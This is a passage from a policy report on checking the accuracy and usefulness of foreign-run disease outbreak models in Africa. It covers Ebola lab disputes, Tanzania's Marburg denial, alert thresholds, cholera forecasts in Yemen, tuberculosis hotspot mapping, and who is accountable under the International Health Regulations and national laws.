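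Austin Demby, an American official whom CDC and Sierra Leone had asked for an evaluation, found that Metabiota's and Tulane's initial results clashed as often as 30% of the time. One laboratory must be wrong whenever the two disagree, so if they disagree on 30% of samples, at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Comparing their results can't show which one, or reveal samples on which both were wrong. Demby also wrote that the cramped laboratory had a huge potential for cross-contamination, which could have produced the same false positive in both sets of tests.

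Demby blamed Tulane, whose tests he said added no real value, and considered Metabiota's results more accurate. Robert Garry of Tulane said Metabiota's staff had caused confusion by not following protocol. Metabiota's founder, Nathan Wolfe, called that claim "simply false". He said that the errors stopped once "other groups" stopped testing, that Metabiota had tested over 1,800 samples, and that any error rate was within the range seen elsewhere. Results improved after Tulane stopped testing, which fits Demby's view, though Kobinger also credited a Metabiota researcher with tightening procedures. The CDC later took over the testing.

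The second complaint was about the trend in cases. On 11 August 2014, three days after WHO declared an international emergency, Metabiota employees showed an Ebola task force a chart of falling cases with the words "The outbreak is stabilizing." Mikiko Senga, a WHO data specialist, emailed colleagues that it clearly was not. Kobinger said that James Bangura, Metabiota's project coordinator, had told him in July that the outbreak would end in two or three weeks. Kobinger could see otherwise because his laboratory in a nearby town was receiving so many Ebola-positive samples. Bangura denied making any estimates himself.

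Cases in Kenema did start to fall in the second half of August, but by then the virus was moving to more populated areas. The slide was wrong about the country and perhaps only a week or two early about Kenema. Nobody could score its claim properly because it specified neither a place nor a period.

Wolfe replied, "We didn't make forecasts. We loaned individuals to the ministry." If so, the forecast belonged to the ministry, although Senga's email attributed it to Metabiota's epidemiologists. Each report would have needed to name the organisation responsible for it. The data behind the reports were also poor. ReliefWeb's *Ebola diaries* describes how Senga had to piece the outbreak together from scraps of paper, blood samples and hospital records on arriving in June.

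WHO staff knew about both problems within weeks, but the public did not. In July, one WHO expert advised his superior that closing the shared laboratory was the "more prudent" option. Months later, Senga wrote on WHO's website that Metabiota and Tulane staff had made her work a lot easier. Metabiota won a European Union grant in December 2014 and raised about $30 million from investors in 2015. WHO declined to tell the Associated Press how it had dealt with the complaints.

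### Tanzania's denial of Marburg virus in 2025

In January 2025 the failure was in the Tanzanian ministry's own reporting. According to ReliefWeb's *Tanzania* (2025), WHO told its member states on 13 January that Tanzania had a suspected outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola. The next day WHO publicly reported nine suspected cases and eight deaths in the north-western region of Kagera.

Tanzanian officials disputed this within hours, according to Arise News' *Tanzania Confirms First Case of Marburg Virus After Initial Denial*. Health minister Jenista Mhagama said that all the suspected cases had tested negative and that the country had strengthened its surveillance (Saudi Gazette's *Tanzania denies suspected Marburg outbreak after WHO alert* (2025)). WHO asked for more tests at international reference laboratories (*Tanzania confirms second Marburg outbreak after WHO chief visit*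 (2025)).

On 20 January President Samia Suluhu Hassan, with WHO's director-general beside her, announced that one patient had tested positive for Marburg. The announcement came a week after the minister's denial (BBC, *Tanzania confirms Marburg virus outbreak after initial denial*). A mobile laboratory in Kagera had found the virus and a laboratory in Dar es Salaam had confirmed it (WHO, *Tanzania confirms outbreak of Marburg virus disease*, 2025).

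The outbreak ended with two confirmed and eight probable cases, and all ten patients died (WHO AFRO (2025)). WHO's first public figures, nine suspected cases and eight deaths, were much closer to the final totals than the ministry's zero. Most of the ten patients never had a positive laboratory result, so an evaluator who counted only confirmed cases would record two cases instead of ten.

The first tests may have been correct, since the patient who tested positive may not have been among those whose samples the ministry had called negative. The mistake was to treat negative samples as proof that there was no outbreak while eight deaths remained unexplained.

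If a foreign model had issued a Marburg alert for Kagera on 10 January, an evaluator relying on the minister's denial would have scored it as a false alarm. Waiting another week would have changed the score to a success. The operator could not have settled whether there was an outbreak. WHO had enough information to doubt the denial, but the samples and laboratories were Tanzanian, and one of those laboratories produced the result that ended the dispute. An evaluator should therefore wait before scoring an alert as false, especially when an outside body contests the ministry's finding.

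### Remedies and what they cost

Four arrangements would bring the missing evidence together. Each has a different cost, and none reveals everything.

| Remedy | Failures it can reveal | Main costs | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared log of predictions and outcomes | Missed outbreaks, false alarms, ignored alerts | Regular staff time, embarrassment on both sides | Outbreaks on neither list |
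| Joint evaluation team | Biased forecasts, wrong reference data | Salaries, slower publication | Faults that the members prefer not to publish |
| Operator sends the model to the ministry's data | Biased forecasts, software changes | A server and someone able to run the code | Errors in the data themselves |
| Independent evaluator | Wrong reference data, biased forecasts | Fees, access agreements, shipping of samples | Whatever the parties withhold |

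A shared log joins the operator's dated outputs to the outcomes in the ministry's alert log. Each side keeps a copy, so neither can quietly change an entry. Congo's BVD epidemic has nearly produced such a log. The public repository of case data supplies dated outcomes. The national laboratory INRB and a University of Kinshasa institute lead it, in collaboration with the University of Oxford and Northeastern University, according to Feedbagel's *Epidemiological data and scripts for the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak (BDBV)*. Some operators supply dated predictions. For example, Epistorm's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (2026), the hub of Northeastern's modelling group, lists four numbered reports on the outbreak's size and the risk of its spreading abroad. Numbered reports also let a reader see when the assumptions changed, such as when Bunia's airport reopened on 2 June.

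Outsiders have used the repository both to follow the outbreak and to check the data. genomicepi's *Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak Dashboard* is a public dashboard built on it. Son used the data up to 4 June for a two-week forecast in *Ebola Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak, DRC 2026*, and noted that one daily report was missing, that the town of Mongbwalu also appeared as "Mongbalu", and that the confirmed total had dropped by 25 on 30 May. The forecasting software does not accept negative daily counts, so Son entered zero for that day. As a result, the daily counts add up to 25 more than the official total, an excess of about 7% at the time. Readers can find this discrepancy because both the data and Son's code are public.

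Son also assumed that 80% of infections were being reported, which gave an estimate of 103 new infections a day. At 35%, the middle of Africa CDC's August range, the same counts would imply about 235 a day. No one could have corrected that assumption from the repository alone.

Dated public counts also showed that the six-month projections for Congo in an August preprint were too low. The preprint, *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026), is by a team led from Bukavu in eastern Congo. One author works at the provincial laboratory in Bunia, so being close to the outbreak did not prevent the error.

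A shared log costs little money, but publishing it carries a larger political risk. A ministry that publishes unconfirmed alerts may face travel restrictions over a rumour, and an operator that publishes its misses may lose customers. They could keep the log private at first and publish each entry after, say, 90 days. Congo's scientists face a further risk because INRB shares virus genomes openly, through a project described in Nextstrain's *BDBV outbreak resources* (2026), and foreign groups with more analysts could publish findings from them first.

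Joint teams can explain figures that a foreign modeller would misread. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) updated the estimate by the Imperial team and its partners in June. Four of the 18 authors work at Imperial, six at WHO, one at Uganda's health ministry and seven at institutions in Kinshasa. Their range for 27 May was about 280 to 2,520 cases, far wider than the 400 to 900 they had given a week earlier.

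The top of that range assumes that all 240 suspected and confirmed deaths were due to Ebola. If only 30% were, the estimate falls to 756. Imperial's modellers could not find out the true share, but the ministry's investigators could, by testing samples from the dead and interviewing families. The bottom of the range comes from the method based on travel to Uganda. At least two of the three infected travellers had reportedly gone there for medical care, so ordinary travel figures do not describe them well. Counting only one of the three would cut the central estimate from 945 to about 315.

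Joint authorship did not lead to the release of more data, though. One author worked at Congo's public health institute, but the estimate still used the last suspected figures the institute had published. The team was also estimating the epidemic, not evaluating a model. An evaluation team would need members from both sides and an agreement at the start to publish its findings, whatever they were.

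The ministry can run a foreign model without sending patient records abroad. The operator gives the ministry a copy of its software, the ministry runs it on its own records, and only the scores leave the country. Imperial's code for the BVD estimate is public, so INRB could rerun it with the dates on which individual patients fell ill. The ministry needs a suitable computer and someone who can get foreign software running and interpret the result, and the person is harder to find. An operator that sells its software may refuse to share it.

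This remedy works poorly for systems that scan the news, because most of their value comes from the incoming articles. The ministry could instead collect 50 old local news reports, half about outbreaks it later confirmed and half about events that turned out not to be outbreaks, and ask the operator to run them through its current software. Repeating the test with the same reports every year would also reveal unannounced changes to the software.

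Independent evaluators are most useful for finding errors in reference data, since a ministry that repeats its own tests may repeat its own mistakes. A laboratory that processes 2,000 samples a year could send a random 100 to a second laboratory for retesting. If ten results differed, the rate of disagreement across all 2,000 would probably be between about 5% and 18%. Shipping infectious samples is expensive and slow, so a ministry might prefer a visiting team with its own equipment.

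An evaluator who is not fully independent can still be useful if outsiders can check the evidence. GDELT competed with HealthMap, but its criticism of HealthMap was useful because anyone could check the dates it cited. Demby's judgement of the two Kenema laboratories was harder for outsiders to check because it appeared only in an email. A ministry should therefore require evaluators to publish their evidence and the name of whoever paid them.

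A ministry with the resources for only one remedy should start with the log, because a joint team or an outside evaluator would need it anyway. Once a year, the operator and the ministry could match their two lists of events and estimate how many outbreaks both missed. With 30 entries on one list and 40 on the other, this would take one person on each side perhaps a day.

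## Whether an alert leads to a better response

A health ministry can use a log of predictions and outcomes to measure a model's accuracy, but not to tell whether the model has helped anyone. An alert helps only if it arrives early, officials believe it, a team checks it, and someone then does something they otherwise would not have done. Outsiders can't tell whether BEACON's unresolved alert from Beni changed anything.

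Some evaluations measure usefulness by asking staff. In late 2016, soon after cholera broke out in Yemen, Mayad, Alyusfi and colleagues interviewed the people who ran the country's electronic warning system in one governorate (*An Electronic Disease Early Warning System in Sana’a Governorate, Yemen*, 2019). The system scored 83% for usefulness, based on the answers of six senior officials. The team did not measure how many outbreaks the system caught or how many of its alerts were real. In the same survey, 20 of the 25 health workers who filed reports disagreed that laboratory tests were always available, so many alerts would have been hard to check.

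### Why most alerts from a good model are false

Suppose a model covers 50 districts for 20 weeks, or 1,000 district-weeks, and outbreaks begin in 10 of them. Its sensitivity (the share of outbreaks it flags) is 90%, so it flags 9. Its specificity (the share of district-weeks with no new outbreak that it leaves unflagged) is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50. Only 9 of the roughly 59 alerts, about 15%, are real.

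The share of alerts that are real is low because outbreaks are rare. If only one of the 1,000 district-weeks had an outbreak, the same model would give on average about 50 false alerts and 0.9 real ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be real. To work out this share, a ministry needs to know how often outbreaks occur in its own districts, as well as the operator's figures for sensitivity and specificity.

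Field teams that don't expect many false alerts may stop trusting a model that is working as designed. If 15% of alerts are real, ten alerts in a row will all be false almost a fifth of the time. The ministry should tell district teams the expected share of real alerts before the first alert goes out.

### Setting the threshold by what teams can check

A higher alert threshold gives fewer false alerts but misses more outbreaks. The table below uses the same 1,000 district-weeks with 10 outbreaks. The last two columns show how many outbreaks teams would find if they could investigate 40 or 60 alerts in the 20 weeks, picking at random when there are more alerts than they can investigate.

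| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Found with 40 checks | Found with 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 85% | 9.5 | 149 | 6% | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Middle | 90% | 95% | 9 | 50 | 15% | 6.2 | 9 |
| High | 80% | 98% | 8 | 20 | 29% | 8 | 8 |

If teams can make 40 checks, the high threshold is best, although it has the lowest sensitivity. If they can make 60, the middle one is best. The low threshold would catch the most outbreaks if teams could check every alert, but they would never reach most of them. If the operator sends the score behind each alert, teams can start with the highest scores and avoid most of this problem.

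Lowering the alert threshold from high to middle adds about 31 investigations and finds one more outbreak. Lowering it from middle to low adds about 100 investigations and finds half an outbreak more, or about 200 investigations per additional outbreak. A ministry might accept 31 investigations per additional outbreak for measles, but 200 only for Ebola.

A cheap first check can reduce the number of field visits. If an officer phoned a local clinic about each of the middle threshold's 59 alerts, ruled out 80% of the false ones and wrongly dismissed one real alert in ten, teams would make 18 field visits and find 8.1 outbreaks. The high threshold finds about as many outbreaks with 28 visits.

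### The 7-1-7 target and Uganda's review

The 7-1-7 target gives a health system seven days from the start of a suspected outbreak to detect it, one day to notify the responsible authority and seven days to complete the early response. According to *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* (Jean Louis, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), the non-profit Resolve to Save Lives proposed the target, and WHO made it the main measure in its 2023 guidance for reviewing responses. The early response consists of seven actions, including an investigation, laboratory confirmation, patient care and public information. A model can speed up detection, but most of the response actions depend on people and supplies.

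Uganda's health ministry held a two-day review of its response to the BVD epidemic in July 2026. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* (Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country met all three targets, for detection, notification and response, and compares its results with those from 41 earlier public health events in five countries.

| Interval | Target | Uganda, 2026 | Earlier events that met the target |
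|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence to detection | 7 days | 6 days (8 to 14 May) | 54% |
| Detection to notification | 1 day | Under 1 day (14 May) | 71% |
| Notification to end of early response | 7 days | 2 days (14 to 16 May) | 49% |

By 8 July Uganda had 20 confirmed cases, 15 from Congo and five from transmission within Uganda. The alert that started the response came from a community leader, not a model. The leader contacted the ministry's director general of health services, and Uganda had also received informal notice of suspected cases in Ituri.

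The intervals depend on which dates the reviewers chose. For an imported disease, they counted emergence from the day the first infected person crossed the border, which is reasonable for judging Uganda but leaves out the months when the virus spread unnoticed in Congo. The detection date is also open to question, because a private hospital in Kampala took the first patient's sample on 11 May, three days before the community leader's call. If staff there already suspected an unusual disease, detection and notification each took three days, and Uganda missed the one-day target for notification. The total is six days either way, so it is safer to compare between countries.

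In Congo, ten days passed between the alert of 5 May and laboratory confirmation, partly because the first test could not detect the virus. Confirmation is one of the seven early actions, so Congo missed the response target even without counting the two months or more before the alert.

Kayiwa and colleagues suggest that Uganda's speed reduced transmission, since only five of 20 patients caught the virus in the country. They have no comparison group, and they attribute the small number mainly to contact tracing, border screening and public information. The 74 participants were largely reviewing their own work, so they may have judged it generously. The participants also met eight weeks after the declaration, rather than the one or two that WHO recommends, because the ministry did not want to take staff away from the response.

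A foreign alert service would not fix most of the bottlenecks the review found. Health workers, particularly in private clinics, were slow to suspect Ebola because they had learned to look for bleeding. Uganda and Congo shared little surveillance data, and some partner organisations worked outside the national coordination system. The ministry also ran several electronic reporting systems that exchanged data poorly, and the review proposed remedies for them one at a time. A new foreign dashboard could make that problem worse unless its alerts go into a system that staff already use.

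### Nearly 195,000 alerts in Congo

During the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo, responders ran an alert system in and around the city of Beni. The alerts came from people rather than a model, but the system's records give an idea of the work involved in checking alerts. Community members, clinics and search teams reported possible patients, many through free telephone numbers. Operators removed duplicate reports and sent a team that included an epidemiologist to investigate. If the team judged that the person met the definition of a suspected case, it arranged isolation and a laboratory test.

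Keita, Lucaccioni and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Early Warning, Alert and Response System for Ebola Virus Disease*, counted 194,768 alerts from three health zones in just under two years. Teams investigated all but 434 and accepted 30,728, or 15.8%, as suspected cases. Of these, 801 were confirmed and three were classed as probable, which is one case for every 242 alerts. Teams began 97% of the investigations within two hours, probably partly because 63% of the alerts came from search teams already visiting clinics, pharmacies and churches.

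The evaluation reports a positive predictive value of 49%, meaning that about half of the accepted alerts met the written definition of a suspected case when the evaluators checked the records. Only 2.6% of accepted alerts turned out to be Ebola. The reported sensitivity of 85% means that teams accepted 85% of the alerts that met the definition. Nobody knows what share of Ebola patients the system found, because teams did not test the people whose alerts they dismissed. Keita and colleagues report that no dismissed alert became a confirmed case, but that count would miss anyone who died at home untested.

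Alerts became less likely to identify real cases as the epidemic faded. Almost two-thirds of them came in the first half of 2020, after cases had declined, and the daily number peaked at 922 in March. Teams kept checking alerts because one missed patient could restart the epidemic.

Beni reported 36 alerts a week per 1,000 people, while the two rural zones, where armed groups operated, reported about 2.5. Insecurity and the system's later expansion to the rural zones probably explain much of this difference. An Ebola risk map from a model trained on these alerts could show where teams were able to travel instead of where the risk was.

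Keita and colleagues estimate that the system cost $1.80 per alert and $438 per case found, and they call it cost-effective. Their costs include items such as staff allowances, vehicles and telephones, but not laboratory tests. They did not compare the system with a zone that lacked it or with another way of finding patients. They acknowledge that they could not estimate its effect on the epidemic, which vaccination and contact tracing were also slowing.

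### From seven days to two

A WHO official told ICT&health in October 2026 that epidemic intelligence had cut detection time in Africa from seven days to two. Whether this is true depends on the point from which detection time is measured, which outbreaks are counted and which years are compared.

Earlier data do show faster detection. Impouma, Roelens and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region*, measured the time from the first patient's symptoms until national authorities learned of the outbreak. The median fell from 14 days in 2017 to seven in 2018 and four in 2019. The improvement remained after the team adjusted for the type of disease, which matters because the median was two days for outbreaks spread by food or water and 28 for vaccine-preventable ones. Over the same years, the median time from detection to notifying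 WHO rose from one day to four, which offset part of the gain.

The share of outbreaks with both dates needed to calculate detection time fell from 73% in 2017 to 54% in 2019, and those with poor records may be the ones that authorities found late. For the most recent year, detection also tends to look faster than it really was, because a count made in January leaves out an outbreak that began in December but went unnoticed until March.

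A median of two days from first symptoms would be hard to reconcile with Moussana and colleagues' 2024 data, in which the first patient in an outbreak took a median of four days to reach a health facility. Media monitoring can pick up an illness before then, but it would have to do so in at least half of all outbreaks. The two days are more likely counted from a later point, such as the first report.

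Even if the figure is right, the cause is uncertain. Impouma and colleagues give several possible reasons for the earlier gains, including WHO's new emergencies programme, donor support and wider use of routine reporting. They note that in 2018, countries verified and reported about a quarter of the region's events after WHO's media monitoring had picked them up. That share is substantial, but it doesn't show how much later the ministries would have found those outbreaks on their own.

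To establish the claim, WHO would need to publish a list of outbreaks with the dates of first symptoms and detection and the source of the first signal. It could then compare countries that joined EIOS at different times. If the system speeds up detection, the time from first symptoms to detection should fall after each country joins, and by more than in countries that had not yet joined. WHO should also report detection times for the slowest tenth of outbreaks, because the median can be two days even when an epidemic like BVD goes unnoticed for two months.

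### Cholera forecasts in Yemen

In April 2018 UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, began using two weekly forecasts to decide where to focus cholera prevention in Yemen, where civil war had damaged water and sewage systems. The University of Florida sent a map of cholera risk for the next four weeks, and Britain's Met Office sent rainfall forecasts, with funding from the British government. A study summarised by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) estimated that a week with 25 mm of rain raised a person's chance of suspected cholera over the next ten days by 42%, compared with a dry week.

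*Yemen Case Study* (Barciela, Bilge and colleagues, 2021) describes how officials used the forecasts. Every Wednesday, they listed the districts with the most cholera and the number of days of heavy rain forecast for each, then rated the risk in smaller areas from 1 to 3. Where the risk was high, teams could add more chlorine to the water, clear sewers that tended to overflow and broadcast hygiene advice on the radio. The Met Office issued its forecast on Mondays, so the first two days it covered had passed before officials met.

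Suspected cholera cases in Yemen fell from 987,000 in January to November 2017 to 311,000 in the same months of 2018, a drop of 68%, although the case study gives 63%. A 2018 BBC headline, *Yemen cholera epidemic 'controlled' by computer predictions*, presented the forecasts as the cause. The Met Office's *Early Action for Cholera (EACH)* reports only that UNICEF attributed the drop to the forecasts "anecdotally". Its example of the drop is one week that had 50,000 cases in 2017 and 2,500 in 2018.

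The timing suggests that the forecasts were not the main cause of the fall in cases. Cases peaked at just over 50,000 in the first week of July 2017, so the Met Office's example starts at or near the peak. *Cholera epidemic in Yemen, 2016–18* dates the decline from 3 July 2017, nine months before the forecasts began. Yemen also started cholera vaccination in 2018 and changed its definition of a case, and the new definition alone could have lowered the count. Laboratories had tested only 2,706 samples from more than a million suspected cases, so the true number of cholera patients in both years is uncertain.

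The forecasts' accuracy was modest. *Combating cholera by building predictive capabilities for pathogenic Vibrio cholerae in Yemen* (Usmani, Brumfield and colleagues, 2023) reports an overall accuracy of 72% for the risk model. In the nine governorates with more than 100,000 cases each, the model correctly predicted whether cases would rise or fall 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The paper does not compare the model with a simple rule such as "the same direction as last week". Barciela and colleagues found that forecasts of heavy rain could misplace the rain by 160 km or more, while the average Yemeni district is about 40 km across.

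Usmani and colleagues also found that the risk model's scores correlated significantly with cases in 11 of 21 governorates in 2018, down from 19 in 2017. They think the weaker match is probably a sign that prevention was working. That may be right, but if a good match counts as evidence for the model and a poor match as evidence for the response, no result could count against either. Both evaluation teams include people from the institutions that produced the forecasts.

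A modestly accurate forecast can still be useful if the action it prompts is cheap and worth taking anyway. UNICEF called its measures "no regrets" actions, because clean water helps a neighbourhood even if the forecast rain never comes. It therefore worried more about missed rain than about false alarms, which justifies a much lower alert threshold than for an Ebola team. The approach still had a downside, because by 2020 staff had noticed fatigue among volunteers and among families who were too hungry to worry about a disease they could not see.

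UNICEF had also lost interest in the risk model by then. One staff member said it gave no information "that is not already known", because after four years people knew where and when cholera came back. The team continued to use the rainfall forecasts, but some successes credited to them may not have needed a forecast. In February 2019, for example, UNICEF repaired a damaged sewer in Sana'a because it knew that the rains usually began in March. The forecast for Cyclone Luban was more clearly useful because it let UNICEF send teams and supplies to places in the storm's path.

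### Tuberculosis screening at predicted hotspots

Tuberculosis programmes have better data on whether predictions help, because each screening visit produces results within days. In active case finding, health workers go into communities and test people who have not come to a clinic. Programmes can use a model to choose where to screen, then count how many patients they find per person screened.

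*Effectiveness of Using AI-Driven Hotspot Mapping for Active Case Finding of Tuberculosis* (Alege, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a platform from EPCON, a Belgian company, in four Nigerian states. The software divided the states into 7,088 areas of about 10,000 people each. It used earlier screening results and data on poverty, crowding and access to care to predict the share of people in each area who would test positive for tuberculosis. Field teams could choose sites using these predictions or, as before, clinic reports.

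Screening took place at 128 sites in predicted hotspots and 729 sites elsewhere. In every state, the share of people found to have tuberculosis was at least 1.7 times higher in the hotspots. But in Lagos, the share was lower at the median hotspot site than at the median other site, and a few sites with very high shares raised the average.

This was a retrospective comparison without random assignment of sites. Teams that chose to use the platform may have been better organised or may have tested a larger share of the people they screened. The model also retrained on screening results every two or three months. If the evaluators used its latest predictions to classify sites, a site could have been labelled a hotspot because screening there had already found many patients. Some members of the evaluation team work for EPCON.

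A simpler method gave a similar gain elsewhere in Nigeria. *Identifying Hot Spots of Tuberculosis in Nigeria* used clusters of known patients' homes in 14 states to find hotspots. Screening found tuberculosis in 3.8% of people in the hotspots and 2.14% of people outside them, so workers screened about 26 people to find each patient in a hotspot, compared with 47 elsewhere. This analysis was also retrospective. *AI-Driven Tuberculosis Hotspot Mapping to Optimize Active Case-Finding*, which describes a platform in Uganda, cites an earlier study in which workers found tuberculosis in 3.7% of people when they screened patients' contacts and people in slums, markets and bus stations, compared with 0.3% in health facilities. A programme should therefore compare a foreign model with sites chosen by local knowledge rather than with general screening.

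*Geographical targeting of active case finding for tuberculosis in Pakistan* (Zaidi, Mahfooz and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a stronger test, a planned stepped-wedge trial in which every area eventually switches to sites chosen by software, in random order. Areas that have not yet switched serve as the comparison group. The random order makes it much less likely that the software will look effective only because better teams chose to use it.

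### Comparisons a ministry can build in

A ministry can create a fair comparison whenever it has more alerts than it can check. If eight districts have similar scores and teams can visit only four, the ministry can pick the four at random and compare what happens there over the next month with what happens in the other four. It should exempt diseases such as Ebola, where leaving an alert unchecked could cost lives. The same approach would have worked in Yemen, where teams could have chosen some districts using case counts alone and others using case counts and rainfall forecasts.

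Malaria cases usually rise weeks after heavy rain, so an early warning can leave time to deliver medicine. Togo has requested money for a fourth round of preventive medicine. If it receives the money, its health ministry could compare malaria the next season in districts just above and just below the cut-off in its malaria maps, which should have nearly the same risk. A clear difference would mean that the extra round works in borderline districts and that the cut-off may be too high.

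A trial of alerts should measure an outcome that matters to patients, such as the number of cases per outbreak, or at least the time before help arrives. Suppose alerts raise the share of outbreaks that a team reaches within a week from 50% to 80%. A trial would need about 40 outbreaks with alerts and 40 without to detect that difference reliably. A country with 20 outbreaks a year would take four years to reach that number, but four neighbouring ministries using the same model and trial plan could reach it in one year.

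## Who answers for a foreign-run model

A shared log or a trial can show that a foreign-run model has failed, but neither obliges anyone to explain or fix the failure. Suppose a company in Berlin forecasts few cholera cases for one region of Ghana, and the health ministry moves chlorine and staff elsewhere. Cholera then breaks out in the region and people die. The ministry will face questions from parliament, the press and perhaps the courts. Whether the company faces any depends on rules that governments mostly wrote for other purposes.

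### The three parts of accountability

Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's widely used 2007 definition, an actor is accountable when it has a duty to explain its conduct, a body can question and judge it, and it may face consequences. If the Berlin company sends the ministry a frank account of its mistake, but has no duty to do so and faces no consequences, it is being helpful rather than accountable.

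Transparency means outsiders can see what an operator did. Anyone can check Epiforecasts' published code and data for mistakes, but its modellers owe Congo's ministry no explanation, and the ministry cannot penalise them. An operator can also be accountable without being transparent, for instance if a regulator inspects code the public never sees.

Responsibility means having a task or having caused a result. Metabiota denied that the mistaken 2014 claim about Sierra Leone's Ebola outbreak was its forecast. Until somebody settles whose claim it was, nobody knows whom to ask for an explanation.

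Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation that a court can enforce. Families in Ghana who sued the Berlin company would have to prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that a better forecast would have prevented the deaths, all of which is difficult. Even if a forecast of an 80% chance of a quiet season is well calibrated, an outbreak will follow it one time in five. It makes more sense to judge operators on their conduct, such as keeping logs, testing new versions and reporting faults promptly, than on a single wrong forecast.

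The table asks of each main instrument who can use it, against whom, and what it would do about the cholera forecast.

| Instrument | Who can invoke it | Against whom | Effect on the cholera forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | WHO | The country with the reported outbreak | Ghana must verify the outbreak |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | Nobody until it enters into force | States, and drug makers by contract | None |
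| Data protection law | Patients and the data protection authority | Whoever handles personal data | None, unless the company mishandled patient records |
| Medical-device law | The national regulator | Makers of software for individual patients | Probably none |
| EU AI Act | Anyone, through a complaint to a national authority in the EU | Organisations that supply or use AI in the EU | Very little |
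| Contract | Whoever signed it | The other signatories | Whatever the terms provide |

### International rules bind states

Article 9 of the International Health Regulations allows WHO to consider reports that don't come from governments, which can include news articles and alerts from models. WHO must assess such a report and consult the country concerned before acting on it. Article 10 gives the country 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. If the country turns down WHO's offer of help in assessing a serious event and the risk justifies it, WHO may share what it knows with other governments.

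An alert that BEACON's language model drafts in Boston can pass into EIOS and reach the ministry in Accra as a formal request with a 24-hour deadline. The ministry has to answer for the outbreak, but nobody is accountable for the alert that prompted the request. Even a good model's alerts are mostly false, so ministries depend on WHO staff to screen them before sending requests.

Article 9 gives the ministry a right to the information WHO received, and WHO may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so. The ministry can therefore usually find out which operator issued an alert and ask it for the evidence, though the operator has no duty to reply. When a government disputes a report, as Tanzania did over Marburg virus in 2025, WHO can publicise what it knows and press for more tests, but it cannot impose fines.

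The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR) on 1 June 2024. They took effect in September 2025, except in countries that had rejected them, including the United States. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of governments that can advise but not punish. They also provide for a new "National IHR Authority" in each country, as shown in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), which marks each change to the text.

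The duties listed in the Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* all fall on states, not on the universities or companies that run models. States must report public health events, name a contact point for WHO, and maintain the capacity for surveillance and response. Even states accepted little supervision. The Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore (2024) concluded from the negotiations that governments can agree on matters that aren't too contentious, as long as they don't have to accept strict accountability or enforcement.

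The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is not yet in force. Member states must first finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would set the terms on which countries share virus samples and genetic data in return for vaccines, tests and treatments. In November 2026 governments again promised to finish it in time for the May 2027 World Health Assembly, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement for it to take effect.

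One proposal for the annex, which is about drugs rather than models, shows how an international body could bind companies. Public Citizen's *Trump Pathogen Agreements and Global Equity Proposals* (2026) describes a plan by a group of African states under which manufacturers would sign legally binding contracts with WHO. Raw genetic data would stay with the country that provided them, or with a host it chose, and users would have to accept terms before seeing the data. WHO could similarly require model operators to keep a log and answer ministries' questions before their alerts enter EIOS.

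### National laws protect patients and their records

Data protection laws are the national rules that foreign organisations are most likely to encounter. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 treats health data as sensitive and restricts its transfer abroad, and the Digital Health Act of 2023 requires health data to stay in Kenya, with few exceptions. In *Kenya's Health Deal Is a Stress Test*, Munga and Mosero (2026) cite the case of Worldcoin, which collected biometric data from about 300,000 Kenyans. The authorities suspended its operations in 2023, and in 2025 a court ordered it to delete the data.

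In the Worldcoin case, a foreign company had to defend its actions in a Kenyan court and suffered consequences. But Worldcoin had devices and customers in Kenya, whereas a company that emails forecasts from Berlin may have nothing in the country that a court could seize or shut down. The cholera model may also use only weekly counts by region, which are not personal data unless they are so small that a neighbour could recognise the patient. Producing a bad forecast from lawfully obtained data is not a data protection offence.

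Under medical-device law, regulators check that software classed as a device works as its maker describes, require reports of harm, and can take it off the market. European rules cover software that reads a person's chest X-ray for tuberculosis, but usually not a regional cholera forecast, because EU guidance counts software as a medical device only if it benefits individual patients. The guidance excludes software that only aggregates population data or supports epidemiological studies. Many regulators elsewhere use similar definitions.

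This distinction makes sense for a regulator that investigates injuries to identifiable patients. But a faulty X-ray program may harm the patients of a few clinics, while a faulty risk map can misdirect a whole region's supplies. A model's classification can also change easily. The cholera model would probably become a medical device if it began to score named people by their risk of severe illness.

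Ghana is revising its digital health policy for 2023–2027 to include AI, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026). Such a policy could require every foreign operator to register and name someone to answer questions, but the ministry could not enforce it without a law or contract. WHO, which is helping with the revision, also operates EIOS, so the new rules should cover systems run by Ghana's own advisers.

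Laws and policies also need staff to apply them. PATH's *AI and Public Health* (2026), a summary of expert discussions the health non-profit held with the OECD, reports gaps in how countries validate health AI, approve it and monitor it after approval. A regulator that cannot yet check diagnostic software is unlikely to take on outbreak forecasts soon.

### Phone records in the 2014 Ebola epidemic

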